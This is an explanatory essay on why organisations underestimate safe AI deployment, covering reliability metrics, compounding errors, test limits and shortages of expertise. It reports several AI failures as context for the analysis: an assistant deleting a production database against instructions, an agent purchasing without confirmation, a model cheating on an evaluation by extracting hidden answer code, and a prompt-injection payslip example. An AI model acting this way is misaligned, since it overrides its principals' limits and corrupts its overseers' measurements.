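# Why organisations underestimate the difficulty of deploying AI safely: expertise, competition and engineering practice

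## What safe deployment involves and what organisations may be underestimating

Deploying an AI system means putting it to real use, whether for customers or inside the organisation that built it. Its mistakes, which waste some of the testers' time before deployment, can harm other people once it answers patients, screens loan applications or edits a company's files. Safe deployment means keeping such harm unlikely and limiting any that occurs. Somebody has to find out how the system behaves in its setting, decide what it may do without approval, monitor it while it runs, and change it or switch it off when it misbehaves.

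Many organisations deploy AI systems before they can show that the systems behave acceptably. A common and plausible explanation is that they underestimate how hard it is to deploy AI safely, though "underestimate" can mean several things here. Some organisations may instead understand the difficulty and deploy anyway.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from a system. The model is the trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The system is the model together with whatever makes it usable, such as a chat window, a filter or a link to a database. An organisation can therefore buy an excellent model and build a poor system around it. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system. The user sets the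 goal and the agent works out the means, so its actions can surprise the user.

### Capability, reliability and safety

Capability is what a system can do at its best. Reliability is how consistently it does what it should across repeated and varied use. Bengio and colleagues define a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through deliberate misuse or malfunction.

Replit's AI assistant, which writes and runs software for customers, once deleted a production database, the live data behind a working product, although its instructions forbade this. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite the case as one of several in which an agent that had looked capable in its maker's own assessments failed in use. The assistant could write code, but it did not follow a plain instruction, which is a failure of reliability, and nothing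 between it and the live data stopped the command, which is a failure of safety. Making the assistant better at writing code would not have fixed either failure. A system can also have very little capability and be extremely reliable within it, as a pocket calculator is.

Rabanser and colleagues draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to make finer distinctions. They ask whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task (consistency), copes when conditions change (robustness) and can identify when it is likely to fail (predictability). They also ask how bad the consequences are when it does fail (safety, in a narrower sense than Bengio and colleagues use).

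An average score doesn't show most of this. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks. The first always succeeds on four kinds of task and always fails on a fifth, while the second fails one time in five on any task. To tell them apart, Rabanser and colleagues run each task many times, take the share of successes *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)² and average the result over all tasks. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and one it passes half the time scores 0. The first agent therefore scores 1 and the second 0.36. The difference matters a good deal to whoever runs the agents, because only with the first can they send the kind of task it fails to a human.

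To score safety, they multiply the probability that the agent breaks a constraint by the average severity when it does, then subtract the result from 1. They leave this score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average.

Safety in the broad sense depends heavily on the setting in which the system is used. The essay *AI safety is not a model property* argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can settle safety questions by looking at a model alone. For example, a model that drafts letters for a clerk to read poses a different hazard from the same model with permission to send them.

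### From the developer to the person affected

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to assess loan applications. One company trained the model, a software firm built a loan-assessment product on it, and the bank bought the product. A loan officer opens a case, and an applicant learns that the bank has turned her down.

The developer is the company that trained the model, and a frontier developer is one of the few that train the most capable models. A deployer is an organisation that uses a model, usually one built by someone else, in its own products or operations, so the software firm and the bank are both deployers. The EU's AI Act defines the roles differently. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. The software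 firm would normally count as a provider under the Act.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, trace what each party in such a chain knows and controls. Applied to the loan, the picture is roughly this:

| Who | Can see | Can test | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training and its known weaknesses, but not the loan desk | The model, on general tasks | The model and its basic instructions |
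| Software firm | Its own product and the model's answers | The product with the model inside it | Instructions, tools and permissions |
| Bank | Its applicants, its procedures and the cost of an error | The product, on its own past cases | Which cases the agent handles, and what it may decide alone |
| Loan officer | One case and one output | Little beyond asking again | The request, and whether to follow the output |
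| Applicant | The decision | Nothing | Nothing, short of a complaint |

*Position is Power* (2025) describes layers of instructions in which the developer's outrank the deployer's, and the deployer's outrank the user's. The loan officer may not know that the other layers exist.

No party in the table sees the whole deployment, and the developer cannot make up for this by testing more, because it does not know who the bank's applicants are or how a wrong refusal would affect them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore divides the work. Developers build the test environments and grading methods, and deployers set the criteria that fit their own setting, including how much autonomy to give an agent and when to widen or narrow it. Reed and colleagues point out that deployers are often smaller and less technically able than developers, yet they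 adapt the model for the places where harm occurs.

Companies in the chain also often fail to warn each other about risks. Reed and colleagues give several reasons. A company may withhold what it knows, most likely for commercial reasons, or it may not realise that it has created a risk. The risk may also arise only when products are combined, so that the model and the loan product each pass their own tests and the problem appears only at the bank. Refusals are also hard to explain. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her, the bank cannot probe the model as it could one of its own. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes the result as explanations built on other companies' explanations, which become less reliable with each step.

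### Use inside the developer

Developers also deploy systems internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They distinguish this from development, when the system is not yet doing operational work. A developer has therefore deployed a new model once its engineers use it to write the company's code, analyse experiments or help design the next model, even if no customer ever uses it.

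When a company uses its own AI system internally, it is both developer and deployer, so the gaps in knowledge between companies largely disappear, but other difficulties arise. Kwon and Casper note that internal systems often run with fewer safeguards, sometimes as "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. They may also have permissions that no customer would get, such as changing experimental code or starting a training run. Outsiders learn about flaws in these systems only if the company discloses them, because there are none of the complaints, press reports and independent tests that follow a public release.

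*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. If so, the risk begins before release. The AI Act's definition of "putting into service" includes a provider's own use, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the Act's application to internal deployment as an open question.

### Three ways to underestimate the difficulty

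The bank's managers may underestimate how often the agent will fail. They see it handle thirty applications well and expect it to do as well on the next thirty thousand, but errors that are rare at each step add up over many steps and many applications.

They may instead have a fair idea of the failure rate but misjudge the work needed to prevent or contain the failures. Safety work is the time, staff and computing power that an organisation spends on finding, preventing and limiting harm from a system, and the price of the product does not include it. At the bank, staff have to list the ways a decision could go wrong, restrict what the agent can read and alter, and test it on past applications. They have to repeat those tests whenever the developer updates the model, and they have to read the logs. Somebody also needs the authority to switch the agent off, even when the bank is busy.

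Or managers may understand the work but wrongly assume that their good IT department can do it. *the factory gate fallacy*, a forum essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, warns against this assumption. Skill at protecting networks does not equip a team to notice that a medical model disadvantages one class of patients, or to judge whether an agent needs permission to alter client records as well as read them. The mistake is also hard to notice from inside the organisation, because people who have never designed an evaluation (a structured test of what a model or system can do or tends to do) have little to measure their own skill against.

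These errors need different corrections. A bank may learn its agent's true error rate and still not know how much a fix would cost, or it may set a generous safety budget but give it to people who cannot use it well.

### Misjudging a risk and accepting it

Suppose now that the bank did almost no testing. It may have underestimated the risk, or it may have estimated the risk correctly and decided that the savings were worth it. Risk is usually defined as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and organisations differ in how much of it they are willing to take on.

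Accepting a risk is not in itself negligent. Amodei (2026) remarks in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that nobody can reduce risks to precisely zero, and any organisation that deploys anything accepts the remaining risk. Kwon and Casper describe a deliberate trade in internal deployment, where a company can accept the risk of weaker safeguards in return for better performance because it controls the environment and knows its users.

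Accepting a risk is more troubling when someone else bears it, as when the bank saves the money and the applicant loses the house. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) calls this a form of moral hazard, meaning that those best placed to reduce a risk are not always those most exposed to it. An organisation that is less exposed can have excellent information about a risk and still do too little to reduce it.

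An organisation has misjudged a risk if seeing the true figures would make it stop or test more, and has accepted the risk if it would carry on as before. Outsiders can rarely tell which is the case, since thin testing looks the same in both, but there are clues. For example, a bank may check its agent closely for bad loans, which lose the bank money, and hardly at all for wrongful refusals, which mostly harm the applicant. Such a bank evidently knows how to test, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain the gap. Other organisations fall between the two cases because they avoid finding out about a risk that they might then have to act on. They are ignorant of the risk, but more information won't help while they still have a reason to avoid it.

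### The competing explanations

One view is that organisations mainly lack expertise. They want to deploy AI safely but lack people who know how, or fail to give those people time and authority. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) lists limited training and uneven organisational support among the barriers practitioners face. If this view is right, all three kinds of underestimation are common, and training, hiring and better guidance should help.

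Others emphasise competition. In a race, arriving first is worth so much that each competitor gains by moving faster than it otherwise would. A company in a race may fully understand the danger and still cut safety work, because a rival will take the market if the company waits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, warns that a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives, can make AI's risks more acute. Teaching companies in a race about the risk would change little while their incentives stayed the same.

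The opposing view is that organisations are already about as careful as they should be. Customers abandon products that fail them, courts award damages, and a bank that wants to protect its reputation will limit an untried agent to small tasks without being told to. On this view, critics who allege neglect are mistaking ordinary trial and error for recklessness. The argument is weakest for internal deployment, because there are no customers who could leave.

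One proposed remedy is for AI organisations to adopt the methods that engineers in other dangerous industries use for hazardous systems. Before release, they would carry out a hazard analysis, a methodical search for ways the system could contribute to harm. They would also write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. They would then widen use in stages, each with a condition set in advance, and study near misses, the events that could have caused harm but did not. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) similarly recommends that deployers keep measuring an agent's reliability and safety rather than assume that a capable model provides them. Amodei is optimistic about what careful practice can achieve, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

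The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, labels Amodei's position the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that he asserts it more than he argues for it. thezvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but worries that even the best current practice may be badly inadequate for more powerful ones. Reed and colleagues raise a related legal concern, that rules relying on people to foresee and control what an autonomous system does may become increasingly unworkable. Hazard analysis also relies on people foreseeing what a system will do.

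## Why a system that works in a demonstration can fail in use

A demonstration usually consists of a few short tasks that the presenter has chosen and perhaps rehearsed. In use, the system handles longer tasks, thousands of times, on cases nobody picked, and often nobody is there to spot a mistake and start again. It can therefore fail frequently even if the demonstration was honest.

### How errors add up over many steps

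Suppose the bank's agent needs 50 steps to process a loan application, such as opening the file, reading the payslips and looking up the credit record. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, the agent processes about 60% of applications without an error (0.99⁵⁰). At 95% per step, it would complete a three-step demonstration about 86% of the time but a 20-step task only about 36% of the time. To complete 99% of its 50-step applications, it could make only about one error in every 5,000 steps.

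The same formula shows why small improvements in accuracy are valuable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates that a model with accuracy *p* per step can complete a task of ln *s* / ln *p* steps at a success rate of *s*. For a success rate of 50%, a model that is 99% accurate per step can complete 69 steps and one that is 99.9% accurate can complete about 690, though the two would score almost the same on a short test.

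All this assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. Neither assumption holds for real models, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also reports. Their accuracy changes during a task, and they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

Suppose the agent's errors are correlated, so that it gets every step wrong for the 1% of applicants who are paid in a foreign currency and every step right for everyone else. Its steps still succeed 99% of the time on average, but now 99% of whole applications succeed too. This is much better for the bank than independent errors would be, but worse for the applicants paid in a foreign currency, because trying again won't help them.

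*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the assumption that an agent's errors are independent. It ran 19 models on simulated business systems in which an agent has to complete up to 20 subtasks, some of which depend on earlier ones. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when it met them one at a time. If its errors were independent, it would complete about 35% of chains of 20 subtasks. It completed 72.7%. The sample was small (eleven simulated systems), but even the bottom of the 90% confidence interval, 45.5%, is above the predicted rate.

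Wan and colleagues, at the software company Postman, offer two explanations. A model that handles the early parts of a simulated system tends to handle the later parts too, so its errors cluster. The grading also checks only the final result and the earlier steps that affect it. This second explanation gives deployers reason to be cautious about the 72.7%, because a bank may care a good deal about an intermediate error that leaves the final decision intact, such as a credit search on the wrong person.

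Across all the models, success still fell with length, from 93% on single subtasks to 74% on chains of 20, or 61% when Wan and colleagues included the chains that no model ever passed. In 219 failed runs on the long chains, the agents asked for clarification or reported a problem only seven times. In the other 212, they handed in an answer that failed at least one check. If the bank reviewed only the cases that its agent flagged, it would miss nearly all failures of this kind.

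*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the assumption that errors occur independently as a useful but unconfirmed baseline. It also describes an alternative in which a long run tends either to go fine or to go badly wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which. The survey also identifies a failure that a short demonstration cannot reveal. Agents on long tasks often summarise their record of what has happened so far, and the summary may omit a safety instruction given at the start because it hasn't been needed yet.

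Correcting errors can make an agent much more reliable. If the agent performs each step three times and takes the majority answer, and each attempt is independently right 95% of the time, the majority is right 99.3% of the time. A 20-step task then succeeds 86% of the time, compared with 36% when each step is performed once. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) used this kind of repetition to make a model reliably complete a calculation of 196 dependent steps. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete also seems to come mainly from greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

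However, many steps in a loan assessment lack the single exact answer that each step in that calculation had. If the model misreads a payslip in the same way three times, the vote confirms the mistake, so the correlation that helped earlier is harmful here. Some steps also can't be retried, such as sending a refusal letter, which the bank cannot recall once the applicant has read it. *LEAD* (2026) finds that accuracy falls quickly over long sequences of even simple steps when a model cannot recover from an error.

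### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts at the same task. "Pass@k" is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and "pass^k" is the probability that all of them succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k is *p*ᵏ.

Of the two agents that each complete 80% of their tasks, the one that fails one time in five on any task has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and a 33% chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5). The one that always handles four kinds of task and never handles the fifth scores 80% on both measures. A presenter who can restart, or pick the best recording, is showing something close to pass@k, but a bank that processes similar applications every day needs an agent with a high pass^k.

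The choice of measure can hide most of the difference between models. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, models passed between 85% and 92% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only between 42% and 86% all five times. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, scored 26 points lower on the all-five measure than on its average, whereas the strongest models scored only two to four points lower.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released over two years, five times on each task of two benchmarks: GAIA, which requires web searches and work with files, and τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk. All the models were inconsistent, succeeding at a task on some runs and failing it on others. Over the two years, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. The newest models did break rules less often, and their stated confidence matched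 their actual success rate better. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The two results may well be compatible. In Wan and colleagues' simulated systems, every requirement is discoverable and every error message is accurate, whereas an agent on GAIA has to navigate the open web. Consistency probably depends on how orderly the work is. Both tests are narrow, though. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the τ-bench tasks, because earlier researchers had found mistakes in many of the others.

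For banks, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs, and more of them where an error would cost more. It also recommends that testers report each measure separately and set the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. A bank that sets them afterwards will be tempted to choose whatever the agent achieved.

How consistent an agent needs to be also depends on whether a person checks its work, as someone normally does in a demonstration. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably otherwise may be a useful assistant with that checking, but still be unacceptable on its own.

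### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it first times skilled people on each task, most of which are software tasks. It then fits a curve to each agent's results to estimate the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time (its 50% time horizon) or four times in five (its 80% time horizon). Task length here means how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent runs.

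On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. METR (2026) then moved to a larger set and re-estimated 14 models, mostly with modest changes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its numbers from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, lists these values:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
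| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 at 50% success runs from about 5 to 61 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

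If agents made independent errors at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon whatever the rate, since ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 is 3.1. The gaps in the table are wider, probably because tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest. A deployer who knows which tasks fall into each group can get a much higher success rate than the average.

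METR does not publish a 99% horizon, the task length at which a model would succeed 99% of the time. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and a few faulty ones would distort it. For Claude Opus 4.5, making the task six times shorter quadruples the odds of success, from 1:1 (50%) to 4:1 (80%). As a rough extrapolation, if each further sixfold cut did the same, the success rate would reach 94% at about eight minutes and 98.5% at under a minute and a half. However, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, doubling roughly every four months by Metavert's account, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow.

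Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may reflect a change in which tasks researchers give the agents.

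*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam's critique of forecasts based on METR's chart, uses such company data to estimate 80% horizons for real research work. The estimates are 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes inside Google. The benchmark trend would suggest horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of this gap comes from how tasks are timed, because an insider who knows the project may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's testers would. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. The exact ratios deserve little weight, however, because Naam's benchmark figure is extrapolated from a general index of capability.

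METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One task was for models to design new evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

People who judge a demonstration only by its final output can mistake cheating for success. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Metavert reports that the model's 50% horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, though METR endorses neither figure.

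### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the bank tries its agent on *n* past applications and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the bank can rule out any error rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it cannot rule out therefore satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

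For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The managers who watched the agent handle 30 applications well can rule out error rates above about 10%. The next 30,000 applications could still include about 3,000 errors. To support a claim of fewer than one error in 10,000, the managers would need about 30,000 trials without an error. With one error in those trials, they could only claim a rate below about one in 6,300.

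Running that many trials needn't be expensive. A 20-subtask run with GPT-5.5 cost Wan and colleagues 17 cents on average, so 30,000 runs would cost about $5,100. Judging the results is harder. If a loan officer needs ten minutes to decide whether the agent was right, 30,000 cases take 5,000 hours. For some errors, the bank has no answer to check against, because it knows which of its past borrowers repaid but never learns whether the people it turned away would have done so.

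The trials also have to be independent. Running the same thirty applications a thousand times each gives 30,000 results but shows very little about how the system would handle a thirty-first applicant. Wan and colleagues had a similar problem with the chains that no model passed. Each of these chains had 95 failed attempts, and by the rule of three, 95 independent attempts would put the pass rate below about 3%. But the attempts came from 19 models with five tries each. If each model is counted as one case, the data are consistent with a chance of up to 14.6% that a model passes at least once in its five tries. Many of the models also share a developer, and if they are equivalent to only about seven independent cases, the limit rises to 34.8%.

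Testing alone cannot show that very bad failures are very rare. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting that target through testing would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, so aircraft makers also have to argue from the design.

### What changes between the test and the use

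Even 30,000 clean trials are evidence only about cases like the ones the bank tested, and only if the system behaves the same way in use, which is doubtful if the model can recognise a test. Engineers knew of the general problem well before language models became widespread. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google argued that the learned model is a small part of a working system, and that much of the later cost comes from the data feeds and other software around it. They used the phrase "changing anything changes everything" to describe how a change to one input can alter the effect of the others, because the model combines them all.

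*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by D'Amour and colleagues, compared models whose training differed only in random choices, such as the starting values. The models scored about equally well on the ordinary test but behaved differently under new conditions, for example on eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training data. A developer therefore couldn't tell from the test score how a particular model would behave under those conditions.

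Later tests on agents suggest that the weak points have changed. Rabanser and colleagues altered date formats, renamed fields and made tools fail at random, and most models coped well. The models differed much more in how they handled rewording. Some did noticeably worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning, as when a customer writes "end my plan" rather than "cancel my subscription". Rabanser and colleagues caution that they tried only some of the changes that agents meet in practice. Still, a bank whose staff write all the test requests in the bank's own vocabulary could easily miss this weakness.

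The software around a model can affect its performance as much as the input does. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with specialised software around it, and 62.7% with the benchmark organisers' neutral software. A company that buys a model because of one score and then builds its own system around it may get a very different result.

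The rule of three is unreliable when users are hostile, because it assumes that cases arrive more or less at random. An attacker looks for the case that fails and needs to find it only once. If a filter stops 99% of attempts at misuse, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. Attackers can also hide instructions in material the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. For example, a loan applicant could upload a payslip with a line of hidden text that tells the agent to approve the loan. Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their measurements, so an agent could do well on every measure and still be easy to fool.

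When a deployer later gives an agent new tools or permissions, its existing errors can become more harmful without becoming more frequent. For example, a mistake in a letter can do more harm once an agent that only drafted letters is allowed to send them. Additions can also be dangerous in combination. If an agent can both read incoming email and change records, an outsider could send it text that leads it to change those records. Requiring approval for risky actions helps only if the requirement holds in practice. Rabanser and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

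Finally, the supplier may replace the model. The bank's test results then apply to a system the bank no longer uses. The new model may be better on average and still fail on applications that the old one handled. The loan officers have learned where the old model tended to go wrong, so they will look for errors there rather than where the new one makes them. The bank could repeat its tests and widen the new model's use in steps, but few banks will pay for 30,000 judged cases at every update. If the bank reruns 300 applications instead and finds no errors, it can rule out only error rates above about 1%.

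## The expertise explanation: organisations lack the people and the knowledge

When the bank reruns 300 loan applications after a model update and finds no errors, the agent could still be getting almost one decision in a hundred wrong. The bank's managers may well believe that they have tested the new model thoroughly. According to the expertise explanation, most deployers employ nobody who knows what an error-free test proves, or who would think to ask.

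Past experience makes the gap harder to notice. An IT manager who has bought software for twenty years has learned that a short trial and a good contract are usually enough. Ordinary loan software applies fixed rules, so a calculation that passes its test will give the same answer later. A model's answers can vary between runs and with the wording of the request, but the manager's experience hasn't taught him to check for this. The company can also connect a bought model to its customer records without employing anyone who could evaluate the model, whereas it could not build an aircraft without aircraft engineers.

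### What the expertise consists of

"AI expertise" covers several skills that people rarely learn together. One is evaluation, which turns a vague question, such as whether the agent decides loans well, into a test with an answer. The evaluator has to choose the cases, decide what counts as an error and work out how far the result applies. This is hard even for people whose job it is. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of people working on AI in industry and report that practitioners struggle to define a fair output when a model can write almost anything and it is unclear which groups it will affect.

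The bank also needs security specialists who can anticipate an attacker and limit what the agent can reach. Most banks already have a security team, so the scarce part is knowledge of how attacks on AI differ from attacks on other software. This shortage may be smaller than expected, since the risk-management software company Optro reports that only 23% of chief information security officers name a lack of AI security expertise as their top barrier.

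Safety engineering means tracing how a fault in one part of a system could lead to harm, and adding barriers that still hold when another part fails. Chemical plants and airlines employ people who do this, but a bank's lending department has probably never needed them. Surveys of deployers seldom cover this skill, so its scarcity is largely inferred.

Deployers know plenty about the field in which the AI will be used. A loan officer, for example, knows that a self-employed applicant's income can look alarming for innocent reasons. The difficulty is involving such people in testing. Deng and colleagues describe attempts to involve outside specialists that failed because the budget was too small or the timetables didn't match. They also describe healthcare developers who could not easily share data with clinicians because of privacy rules.

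Finally, someone has to design the human oversight, deciding which cases go to a person, what that person sees and how long they have. If the loan officer sees the agent's recommendation before the file and has thirty seconds per case, she will probably accept whatever the agent recommends. Deng and colleagues repeatedly found a shortage of the design and user-facing staff who would normally do this work.

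Skills in evaluation and oversight design therefore seem to be the scarcest, although the evidence is patchy. People who can connect the different skills are also rare. In the reviewed studies, engineers often couldn't explain fairness test results to managers, and specialists in law and ethics couldn't turn a policy into instructions engineers could follow. A bank could employ people with all the right skills and still have nobody who told the tester about self-employed applicants.

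### How missing knowledge can produce confidence

An organisation that knows it lacks expertise may hold back. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 54% of organisations named insufficient knowledge or skills as a hurdle to using AI in their own cyber defences, and 39% named uncertainty about the risk. But a lack of expertise makes an organisation confident when it has tested its system badly and doesn't realise it.

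Suppose there is an even chance that the bank's agent has a serious fault. A skilled tester would find the fault 90% of the time and an unskilled one 20% of the time. If the skilled tester finds nothing, the probability of a fault falls from 50% to

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

If the unskilled tester finds nothing, the risk is 44% (with 0.8 in place of 0.1). Either way, the managers read that the tester found no serious faults. Unless they can tell a good test from a poor one, they may treat a 44% risk as a 9% risk. The unskilled tester will also report no serious faults more often, 90% of the time compared with 55% for the skilled one.

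The organisations that deploy AI are also a selected group, because those that expect more errors are less likely to deploy it. Suppose a hundred banks estimate the error rate of the same agent, and each deploys it if its estimate is below 1%. If the true rate is 2%, every bank that deploys has underestimated it, even if the hundred estimates are right on average. Better expertise would bring the estimates closer to the truth, so fewer banks would deploy by mistake.

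### What practitioners say

The review by Deng and colleagues, published in August 2026, is the fullest account of what people in industry say about their own expertise. It covers "responsible AI", a label companies use for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related matters. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research.

They started with 45 papers they already knew and ran keyword searches in computer-science databases. They also searched databases for other disciplines, reading the first 300 results of each query. Then they followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed studies from 2018 to August 2025 that had gathered evidence from people in industry, for example through interviews or surveys. They left out papers that only presented a tool and studies confined to the public sector.

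More than 120 of the 161 studies found that even people whose job included responsible AI often lacked the expertise and training to do it well. Until about 2022, many developers didn't think fairness or explainability had anything to do with their work. Participants in more recent studies can usually say why such things matter, but far fewer know what to do about them.

Some of the mistakes in the review show how poor testing can reassure people. In a 2020 study, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. In a 2022 study, participants tried to prevent bias by deleting the applicant's sex from the data. This would achieve little at the bank, because job titles and working hours reveal much of the same information. It could also make the remaining bias harder to measure.

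A 2023 study found that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then used the ones they picked to argue that the model was fair. The measures can easily give conflicting results. Suppose that 80 of every 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan and 50 in another, and that the agent approves exactly those who would repay. The agent is perfectly fair under equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among people who would repay. Disparate impact compares overall approval rates, and here the second group's rate is only 63% of the first's. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 80% as a warning. Somebody has to decide which comparison matters for lending, and a team can produce impressive results without being able to make that decision.

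The review also describes several workshop studies in which product managers and user-experience researchers who tried to plan fairness testing said they often underestimated the resources it would take.

However, the review supports a rival explanation at least as strongly. More than 120 studies also report that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development. The review covers 161 studies, so at least 81 must report both problems. In one study, people at small companies and start-ups recognised that they ought to check their models for bias, but had little room to do it because they were struggling to survive, so training would not have helped them much. Low priority may also cause the lack of expertise, because a company that doesn't value the work has little reason to hire or train people for it.

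Developers routinely tested for fairness where their employers helped them learn the tools. Record-keeping lasted longer where it counted towards people's performance targets, and practitioners also learned on the job with help from mentors and colleagues. Deng and colleagues conclude that success in responsible AI work depends less on any single tool than on competent staff, incentives that match the organisation's stated priorities, checks built into normal development and proper support for working with outsiders. They recommend making named people responsible for the results and giving them staff and a way to raise concerns.

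It is harder to say whether these conditions cause success, because only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments. Most relied on interviews, with 27 participants on average, and a well-run company may have both good training and good results without one causing the other. Only nine studies included anyone from Asia, and few looked at generative AI, the kind that writes text or code. The interviewees were mostly engineers, designers and responsible-AI specialists. A bank that employs none of these people would not appear in such studies, so the studies probably overstate the typical deployer's expertise.

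### Official statistics and standards bodies

Intertek's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026* reports that 31% of businesses in the UK government's survey were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Only 24% of that group had cyber security practices or processes to manage AI's specific risks. The law firm Alston & Bird adds that a third of the group had no plans to introduce any.

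The 24% would be higher if it covered only businesses that run AI, because the group includes some that were only considering it and had nothing to protect yet. Small businesses often skip ordinary precautions too. Only 41% had carried out any cyber security risk assessment, down from 48% a year earlier. If a business doesn't assess its email and payroll systems, difficulty understanding AI is probably not why it skipped the AI assessment.

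Larger and more international organisations report more checking. In a World Economic Forum survey, 64% of respondents in 2026 said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment (40% review their tools periodically and 24% assess them once), up from 37% in 2025. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* describes the sample as 804 executives, academics and cyber security leaders from 92 countries. These respondents are likely to work where security already gets attention.

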